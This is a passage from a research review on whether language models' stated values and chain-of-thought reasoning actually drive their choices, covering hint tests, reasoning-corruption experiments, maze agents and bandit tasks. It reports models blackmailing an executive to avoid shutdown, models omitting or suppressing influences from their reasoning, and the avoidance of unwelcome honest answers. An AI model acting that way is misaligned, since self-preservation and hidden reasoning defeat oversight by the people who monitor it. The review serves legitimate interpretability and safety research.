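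The rise supports the objection. Every model gave neutral answers to a large share of the questions about values, from 48.2% to 100%, and the models' priorities predicted their choices much better once those answers were removed. The later fall is harder to interpret because some models, including versions of Mistral's 8B model, gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero in this version therefore doesn't show that decisive answers about values fail to predict decisive choices.

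The 0.7 figure is probably the better guide to whether Llama's firm priorities predict its choices, but it excludes every comparison in which the model stated no priority. If a model answers "it depends" for most conflicts, its answers don't show what it will do in them. That matters for agents because an agent either sends an email or doesn't, although it can often ask its user first.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' stated values affect their choices. They put each model's own ranking into its standing instructions and told it to favour the higher-ranked value in every conflict. Agreement improved modestly in a few models and fell in many others, including the Claude models. So stating a model's values in its instructions is not enough to make it follow them. However, the task was demanding because the model had to identify the values behind both actions and apply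 a list of 16 priorities. In earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite, similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but by about 4% with six.

### Stated priorities within a single kind of decision

Comparing a model's priorities within one task avoids some of these problems. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout information about patients. Each model estimated the probability p that a patient had a certain condition. In response to a separate prompt, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

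Let c_FN be the cost of missing an illness (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Leaving deferral aside, a consistent decision-maker should diagnose the illness when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, or equivalently p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a model says that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. If it waits until the probability exceeds 50%, it is acting as though the two errors were equally bad. Yamin and colleagues estimated the penalties that models assigned to each error from their decisions, then asked the models to state those penalties. All the models had difficulty describing the penalties that best explained their decisions and adopting different ones when told to. The penalties inferred from decisions described the models' actions substantially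 better than the stated penalties did.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines the reasons models give for individual choices. In one set of problems, models chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a simple statistical formula to each model's earlier choices. Across this and two similar sets of problems, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the model named matched the one with the most influence in the formula 61.0% of the time.

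The stated reasons were informative, because they matched the formula more often than the roughly 25% expected if the model named one of the four attributes at random. But an observer could often predict a choice correctly and still get the wrong explanation from the model. Some mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which only approximates how the model chooses.

### From choosing an option to carrying out a task

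A model that chooses an option in a described dilemma is still just producing text. If it answers "report the falsified data", it doesn't have to find the data, write the report or keep going after somebody objects. An agent carrying out a plan makes many smaller decisions, and a tempting shortcut may appear only halfway through. Agents have crossed limits they had just acknowledged. A described dilemma also lists the available actions and makes the moral conflict obvious, whereas an agent may have to notice the conflict for itself.

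Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices in hypothetical cases don't count as revealed preferences, because the model faces no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. A questionnaire about honesty could easily miss this avoidance of unwelcome questions, since a model might still be honest whenever it does answer. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these preferences with the models' stated values, and the consequences of the choices were small.

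Even the preferences a model shows in choices with consequences may not carry over to other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off decisions with those estimated from strategic games, in which the outcome also depends on a partner's moves. In the games, the models gave less weight to the partner's payoff and to environmental outcomes than they did in the one-off decisions.

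Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the quality of models' work as well as their choices. Seven models first chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The resulting rankings were very consistent and predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Three language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

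Judges preferred the text a model wrote when offered an outcome it had ranked highly over the text it wrote for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement, but offering a preferred outcome didn't improve the text. This is strong evidence that, at least for these models and tasks, a consistent ranking need not affect what a model does outside the test that produced it.

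When winning would fund something harmful, however, the model's work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work produced when the prompt named no sponsor or outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, without using the models' own rankings. An objection to harm may therefore affect a model's work even when its ranking of ordinary outcomes doesn't. The experiment measured effort and did not test whether a model would break a rule to obtain an outcome it preferred.

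In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined several kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of the results, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

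## Experiments that test whether written reasoning causes the answer

Researchers also run experiments on written reasoning, because questionnaires can't establish whether a model's words help produce its choices. In hint tests, they plant a clue in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In intervention tests, they cut, corrupt or rewrite the reasoning. Most of these experiments use exam questions, because a single correct answer makes changes in the model's answers easy to count.

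### Hint tests

A typical hint test has four steps:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Researchers ask the question again with a hint that favours a different option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put the correct option in the same position in every sample question in a prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the next question and wrote detailed arguments for it, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

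The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a pattern in the prompt changes the answers while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the prompt must affect the answer by some route other than the reasoning. But this inference depends on the reasoning having stayed the same, and two arguments that don't mention the pattern can still differ in ways that matter to the answer.

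In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't easily explain the omissions.

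Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Over 41,832 runs, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that gave a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that pointed to a previous answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

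Some of the variation comes from the scoring. When three automatic methods were used to score the same 10,276 cases from Young's experiment, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints from a professor, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's test and 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans. A single percentage therefore describes poorly how openly a model reasons.

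*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the models' reasoning with their final replies. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reply in 0.5%. *Lie to Me* suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies, but word counts can't establish that. The search words included "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which could appear in a long chain of thought on almost any subject, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning on any subject.

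Still, someone who reads only the replies would miss a lot. A search word appeared in 93.0% of the chains of thought from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B but in none of its 819 replies.

Hint tests are also becoming harder to run. The online post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends them, but it quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, which made the company's existing tests less informative. If a model follows hints in only a few runs, those runs may be unusual in other ways, and researchers may learn little from them about how the model usually reasons.

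### Whether leaving out the hint matters

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR's August 2025 reply to the hint tests, starts from the idea that a model has little need to write about a hint it can understand at a glance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used maths problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing would almost never work, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

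The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. For example, one expressed the answer, 4,056, as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, the researchers estimated how well the model could work it out without writing anything.

METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This reasoning passes the relaxed standard because it shows both steps, but fails the strict one because it falsely credits a dream instead of the clue.

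Models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even with complex clues. But of the 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

METR then asked OpenAI's o3 to detect whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Its detection rate was still about 99% when the clue was so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to understand it. A chain of thought can therefore reveal that a model used a clue even when it doesn't acknowledge the clue.

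A 96.2% clearance rate may not be good enough for routine use. If one run in 1,000 used a hidden clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use clues reliably, and the researchers worried that this prompt made the models mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether reasoning that leaves out a hint still affects the answer. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning chains that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint. They replaced these chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

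How much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning depended on the hint's form. Most of the influence generally bypassed the reasoning when a metadata tag gave the answer, but more of it passed through when black squares marked the correct options in the sample questions. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

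Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge found only 31% of the real mentions of a hint, so some chains they counted as omitting the hint may have mentioned it. They repeated the test with the dots on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

Another part of their case is less convincing. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, when the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16, which they take as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention never falls as k grows. If each chain independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include a mention 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a supervisor normally reads only one chain.

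An unmentioned hint also seems to influence the reasoning throughout. For 40 exam questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning a model had written with a hint and copied it into prompts without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, not because of any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often comes just before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

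They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check them. A reader who looks for a single lie in such a chain might not find one.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests show what the written reasoning leaves out. To learn whether that reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to alter the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. If an answer stays the same after the second half of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that half to reach it. Young summarizes the results as showing that the text's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

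*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* suggests that this variation arises because the text matters more when the task is hard for the model. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7 or asserting that a wrong option was clearly right. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model either still reached the right answer or followed the planted error to a wrong one.

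| Model | Test | Correct answers without interference | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard reasoning | 40.1% | 65.5% |
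| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | School maths | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | General knowledge | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Hard reasoning | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The pattern is clear in Gemma and Llama but much weaker in the DeepSeek model. That model followed few planted errors even on tests where it did badly, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Its developers had trained it to reason in writing, and the researchers suggest that this taught it to check its steps.

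Comparing whole tests could also mislead, because the planted errors were altered numbers in the maths test and false statements in the others. The cleanest evidence comes from the general-knowledge test, where all the questions have the same format. Gemma followed the planted error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

The researchers also tested both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic. On easy problems, Gemma followed 3.9% of altered numbers and 6.5% of false statements. On hard problems, it followed 64.5% of altered numbers and 18.6% of false statements. Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation in their statistical analysis, but the gap on hard problems shows that the kind of error can matter a lot there.

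Scoring errors account for some of the reported effect. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers and found that the planted error had led to a wrong answer in none of the maths cases, 15% of the general-knowledge cases and 24% of the hard-reasoning cases. The tests stay in the same order as in the reported results, but the differences between them are smaller.

A model that gives the right answer after a planted error may still have relied on its written reasoning. Gemma continued writing after the error, so its later steps may have led to the right answer. It is also hard to tell whether a model ignored an error or noticed and corrected it. The automatic judge classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on the instructions it was given.

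A wrong answer is also ambiguous. A model with little information about a subject may accept a confident false statement because it has learned nothing that contradicts the statement. The planted sentence then acts much like the professor's opinion in a hint test, and the result measures how easily the model is misled as well as how much it relies on its own steps.

### Measuring sufficiency, necessity and the bypass path

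Altering steps one at a time is slow, and researchers must design new errors for each kind of task. Jia and colleagues instead block parts of the model's attention while it produces the answer. They can hide the prompt, so the model must answer from the chain of thought alone, or hide the chain of thought, so it must answer from the prompt alone.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and a hint favours yes. In this invented case, the model gives these probabilities:

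| What the answer can draw on | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and chain of thought | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chain of thought only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prompt only | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The chain is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. Its entropy is

−(0.90 log₂ 0.90 + 0.10 log₂ 0.10) = 0.47 bits,

compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Jia and colleagues calculate this with a separate model, to test whether the text would inform an outside reader. The example assumes that the separate model gives the same probabilities.

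To measure the other two properties, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the bypass path, they compare the full answer with the answer from the chain alone:

0.95 log₂(0.95 / 0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05 / 0.10) = 0.02 bits.

For necessity, they compare the full answer with the answer from the prompt alone:

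0.95 log₂(0.95 / 0.30) + 0.05 log₂(0.05 / 0.70) = 1.39 bits.

Hiding the prompt makes almost no difference, while hiding the chain reverses the answer, so the model is relying on its written reasoning.

Now suppose the model would say yes with probability 0.94 from the prompt alone. The necessity measure falls to 0.001 bits, because the model no longer needs the chain. The bypass measure is still 0.02 bits, because the chain alone would also have produced a yes. The bypass score can therefore be low because the direct route was unnecessary, even if the model used it.

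The measures also have problems in practice. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions with hints. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged following the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The necessity measure ranked the two models in the opposite order, while a measure based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token ranked them in the same order. But the comparison is a weak test of either measure because it treats mentioning the hint as the criterion for faithful reasoning, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

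### Stated motives in the blackmail scenario

Exam questions reveal little about motives, so the email scenario in which some models blackmail an executive is more useful here. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation hardly affected the outcome in this scenario. They started from 20 chains of thought per model that had ended in blackmail. Another model sorted the outcomes after rewriting into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

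Models often restate an idea after it is deleted, so the researchers kept rewriting the reasoning until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted the rewrites. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", needed only about one to four rewrites, the fewest of any kind. Completely removing the idea changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. If the only two outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would mean the blackmail rate rose or fell by about 3 percentage points from 50%.

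Planning sentences stood out as important only when Macar and colleagues kept a removed sentence's idea from returning. One such sentence proposed to email the executive and make clear that his affair would come to light. When they replaced a sentence just once and let the idea return, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important.

The experiment suggests that the model would probably have chosen blackmail without writing the sentence about survival, though an investigator who found that sentence in a transcript might well take it for a confession. The prompt also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so some of the talk of survival may simply be a response to that instruction.

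The model may still have wanted to avoid being shut down. A plan to threaten the executive makes sense mainly as a way to stop him, so the planning sentences may imply the motive without stating it. A motive could also operate inside the network, where editing the text would not remove it.

Macar and colleagues grant this but argue that a model reasoning about a complicated situation usually has to write its goals down. Their argument is more persuasive for a long calculation than for a motive, because a model needs very little reasoning to conclude that a shutdown would end its work.

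Other kinds of sentence did change the decision. When the researchers inserted doubts, ethical considerations or alternatives taken from the model's own continuations, blackmail fell by up to 100% for some kinds. These sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% for handwritten ones. The text a model writes can therefore change what it does in this scenario, although the sentences that look most like an explanation have little effect.

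### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless researchers verify it by other means. Zaman and Srivastava responded to an earlier version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), among other works. The 2026 version acknowledges their point that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argues that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

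The 2026 version sets four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps must matter, so that reversing a claim would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer must really come from the reasoning and not from some unstated factor.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning must follow appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

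The experiments largely support Barez and colleagues. Hint tests have repeatedly shown that the written reasoning leaves out critical causes of the answer. Gemma can still get school maths right after a planted error, which fits a pattern that Barez and colleagues call silent error correction. For example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. No experiment described here shows a model's ordinary reasoning meeting all four conditions at once.

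A text that fails as an explanation can still be one of the causes of the answer, or contain enough for a supervisor to notice that something is wrong. Barez and colleagues accept both points. Their disagreement with METR and with Zaman and Srivastava is narrower than the titles suggest, and depends largely on what the reader needs the text for. An incomplete account may be enough for METR, which wants to detect misconduct, but a doctor checking a diagnosis needs more. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification might help the doctor check this diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error that affects other patients.

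The four conditions may seem too strict, since people also give inaccurate reasons. Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways they can't inspect a person's thoughts. They also point out that training can teach a model to leave its real aims out of its reasoning. These are good reasons to demand verification in medicine or law, but unverified reasoning can still be useful.

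### When the text does causal work

Written reasoning is most likely to cause the answer when the model can't reach it any other way. METR's harder clues are the clearest case, because the models could not solve them without writing out their reasoning. Timing also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, an error planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for an error planted three-quarters of the way through. Part of this difference arises because a late error has fewer remaining steps to affect, but the difference also fits the finding that a model's answer is often fixed before it stops writing.

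Written reasoning is less likely to affect the answer when the model can get the answer without it, for example from a metadata tag or by doing an easy sum, or when the model has already committed to an answer. The reasoning may then contain good arguments that could be deleted without changing the answer.

Written reasoning can also affect an answer without revealing the reason for it. Macar and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview applicants for a computing job, changing only the name on each CV to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention such characteristics in their reasoning. Yet the names affected whether Qwen3-8B made other remarks, such as that a candidate was overqualified, and those remarks affected its decision.

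On average, the choice of remarks statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men. This figure is correlational, and the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. If the figure is roughly right, a manager who read the reasoning would see the remarks that led to the rejection but not why the model made them.

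An agent can follow a simple prohibition in its prompt without reasoning about it in writing, so a sentence it writes about the rule could easily have no effect on what it does. The blackmail experiments show that written doubts or objections can change a model's decision, but they cover only a few models in one invented scenario.

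## Planning tasks in which the best move is known

An agent that does something its user didn't want may have misread the situation or preferred the wrong outcome. It may also have understood the situation and preferred the right outcome, but chosen an action that didn't fit its understanding or its preference. These failures can look the same from the outside. In the blackmail scenario, nobody has an independent record of what the model believed or which outcome it preferred. Researchers therefore also study agents in mazes and simple games, where they know the exact state of the world at every step and can calculate the best move.

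Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a locked door. If it thought the door was open, its belief was wrong. If it knew the door was locked but preferred standing near the goal to fetching the key, its preferences were wrong. If it knew the door was locked and rated fetching the key as better, it failed to act on its own beliefs and preferences. An agent that correctly states a limit and then crosses it may have this last problem.

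### An agent with a key and a locked door

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies this idea to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid, where it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives a text drawing of the whole grid and is told whether it holds the key, but it has no record of earlier moves. It writes its reasoning, then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

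They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes that read from its activations where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for every possible state of the game.

They estimated its preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the set of values that makes an agent's actual choices most probable. For example, if an agent at a junction keeps going up when it could go left, the method gives the cell above a higher value than the cell to the left.

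Write q(s) for the probability that the agent's belief gives to state s, and V(s, a) for the value of the position that action a leads to from s. The expected value of an action is then

E(a) = Σ q(s) × V(s, a), added up over all states.

The belief-action gap, R, is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action taken:

R = max E(a′) − E(a).

In this invented case, an agent is fairly sure that it is in state A:

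| Action | Value in state A (belief 0.8) | Value in state B (belief 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| LEFT | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

If the agent goes up, R is zero. If it goes left, R = 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46. R doesn't depend on which state the agent is actually in. If it is in state B, going left turns out well but is still the wrong choice given what the agent believed.

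The researchers calculate the loss from uncertainty separately. An agent that learned the true state before moving would go up in A and left in B, for an average value of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Not knowing the state therefore lowers the best possible average by 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. An agent that goes left without knowing the state falls 0.64 short of 0.98, losing 0.46 by acting against its belief and 0.18 from its uncertainty.

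### What changed when the model reasoned first

The researchers compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to answer immediately.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs but did not make those beliefs more precise. The location probe's best guess was within one cell of the agent's true position in 95.5% of test cases before reasoning, but in only 60.8% after. The activations just before the move may simply have held less information about the agent's position after reasoning. The model could still attend to the drawing of the grid, so it had not necessarily lost track of the position.

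The fall in R is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated preferences were poor. In states not used for fitting, the estimated values predicted 29.2% of moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the estimates miss what an agent really prefers, its moves will look inconsistent even when they aren't. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in R may come from a better fit to the moves made after reasoning. R also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, but the probes tested the agent's beliefs, so the estimated preferences could still be wrong in those decisions.

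A separate test in a four-room maze gives better evidence that the network held useful information that its moves did not reflect. The researchers kept the same activations but fitted the values to the best moves instead of the agent's own. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations contained enough information to identify the best move almost every time. However, a separate calculation extracted that information, so the result doesn't show that the network itself could use it.

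In three more decisions, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked separately. Three cases can only illustrate the problem, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked when choosing its move.

### When the choice settles

To find out when the model settled on an action, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. Its choice changed six times per decision on average. The median point after which the choice stayed the same was 49% of the way through the reasoning text.

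In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence that announced the final choice. The preferred action had almost always settled before this sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, in chains of thought typically about 1,500 tokens long. In most decisions, however, the chain of thought had already mentioned at least one move as a candidate before the preference settled. Scalena and colleagues found similar early commitment in models that answer questions.

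When the model changed its preferred action, the accuracy of its view of the maze rarely changed. The researchers repeatedly asked it six questions about its surroundings, and the correctness of any answer changed at only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred action. In 161 of the 682, the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those 161, all six answers stayed correct. The reasoning could therefore lead the model away from a good move while its description remained accurate.

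Inserting reasoning from another decision still usually changed the model's move, even when the researchers used only the first tenth of that reasoning. However, the inserted text also described a different situation, so it may have misled the model about its current situation.

In a more precise test, they added one sentence, which told the model to double-check and named its second-choice move as the correct one. They then forced an answer. How often the model switched to the named move depended on how strongly it had favoured its eventual choice:

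| Probability of the eventual choice before the edit | Switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that didn't name a move changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the sentence's content.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a small classifier could estimate fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases.

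The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the information is unused. Their edits left all the earlier tokens unchanged, so the model could still use them to choose a move. Measuring how decided a model is may also be easier than finding the activations that determine its move. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with a similar method on decisions about tool use.

### Why a settled choice can still change

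The model's choice settles halfway through the text, and a sentence added later can still overturn it. These findings are compatible because they come from different conditions. The commitment point is the last change in the preferred action when the model writes without interference, and researchers can identify it only once the reasoning has ended. Adding a sentence tests what happens when the text contains something that the model would probably not have written at that point.

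Suppose a model writes a 1,500-token chain of reasoning and favours LEFT from token 700 onwards. It spends the remaining 800 tokens checking the route and repeating its conclusion, and deleting them would not change its choice. But if a researcher inserts "the correct move is UP" at token 1,000, the model chooses UP. The text after token 700 could still change the choice, which had stayed the same because everything the model wrote there agreed with it.

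The result shows that a sentence added late in the reasoning can still affect the decision. The researchers forced an answer immediately, so the test doesn't show how long the effect would last. With another 500 tokens, the model might have checked the grid and rejected the suggestion, just as it often ignored or overwrote handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario.

The sentence also named a move without giving a reason for it. An agent that follows a written conclusion may not respond the same way to a written consideration, such as "This server is out of scope." That remark doesn't name the next command, so the model can act on it only after working out what it implies.

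### Correct calculations followed by wrong choices

In the grid world, researchers had to estimate what the agent believed and preferred. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by having a model write down the calculation that should determine its choice.

They used a problem called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The agent faces several buttons, each with an unknown average payout, and has 50 presses. It should use the buttons that pay well but also try the others in case one is better. A standard rule, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives a bonus to buttons that the agent has pressed only a few times. In the worked examples by Schmied and colleagues,

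score = average reward + √(1 / number of presses).

A button with an average reward of 0.54 after four presses scores 1.04, and one with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.71. Under the rule, the agent should press any untried button first. Once it has tried them all, it should press the button with the highest score.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games. They report that its reasoning identified the right button in 87% of decisions, although the figures in their own breakdown add up to about 90%. On that breakdown, a correct calculation led to the following choices:

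- The model pressed the right button in 24% of cases.
- It pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried in 64%.
- It pressed some other button in 12%.

After a correct calculation, the model therefore took the wrong action about three-quarters of the time, even though it had been instructed to act on its calculation. This is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning can be correct and relevant without controlling its next action.

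The failure may be narrower than these figures suggest. An agent that never tries the last few buttons repeats the same mistake at every remaining step, so 3,200 presses contain far fewer than 3,200 independent failures. When the researchers made the agents try every button at the start, their results improved greatly. Gemma may generally be able to act on its conclusions but have trouble choosing an option it knows nothing about.

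Written reasoning made some difference. In games with ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned in writing and about 25% when it didn't.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and were rewarded for the payouts they won. Both versions learned to choose better buttons, and the 2B version also explored more. At noughts and crosses, the 2B version's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1. When the 2B version was trained on the bandit task without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning.

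Schmied and colleagues say that this training also narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Better results are only indirect evidence for that, because a model can win more by learning better habits that depend little on the calculation it writes. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that agents trained to imitate the UCB rule learned to outperform it by departing from it and relying more heavily on options that already looked good.

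*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and two smaller models. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pressed the correct button 41.6% of the time. PaperGuide-7B, a model for reading research papers, did so 50.3% of the time. Pressing at random would be right a third of the time, so even PaperGuide-7B gained little from reasoning correctly. But the models reasoned correctly in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, respectively, so these results come from a small and perhaps unusual share of their decisions.

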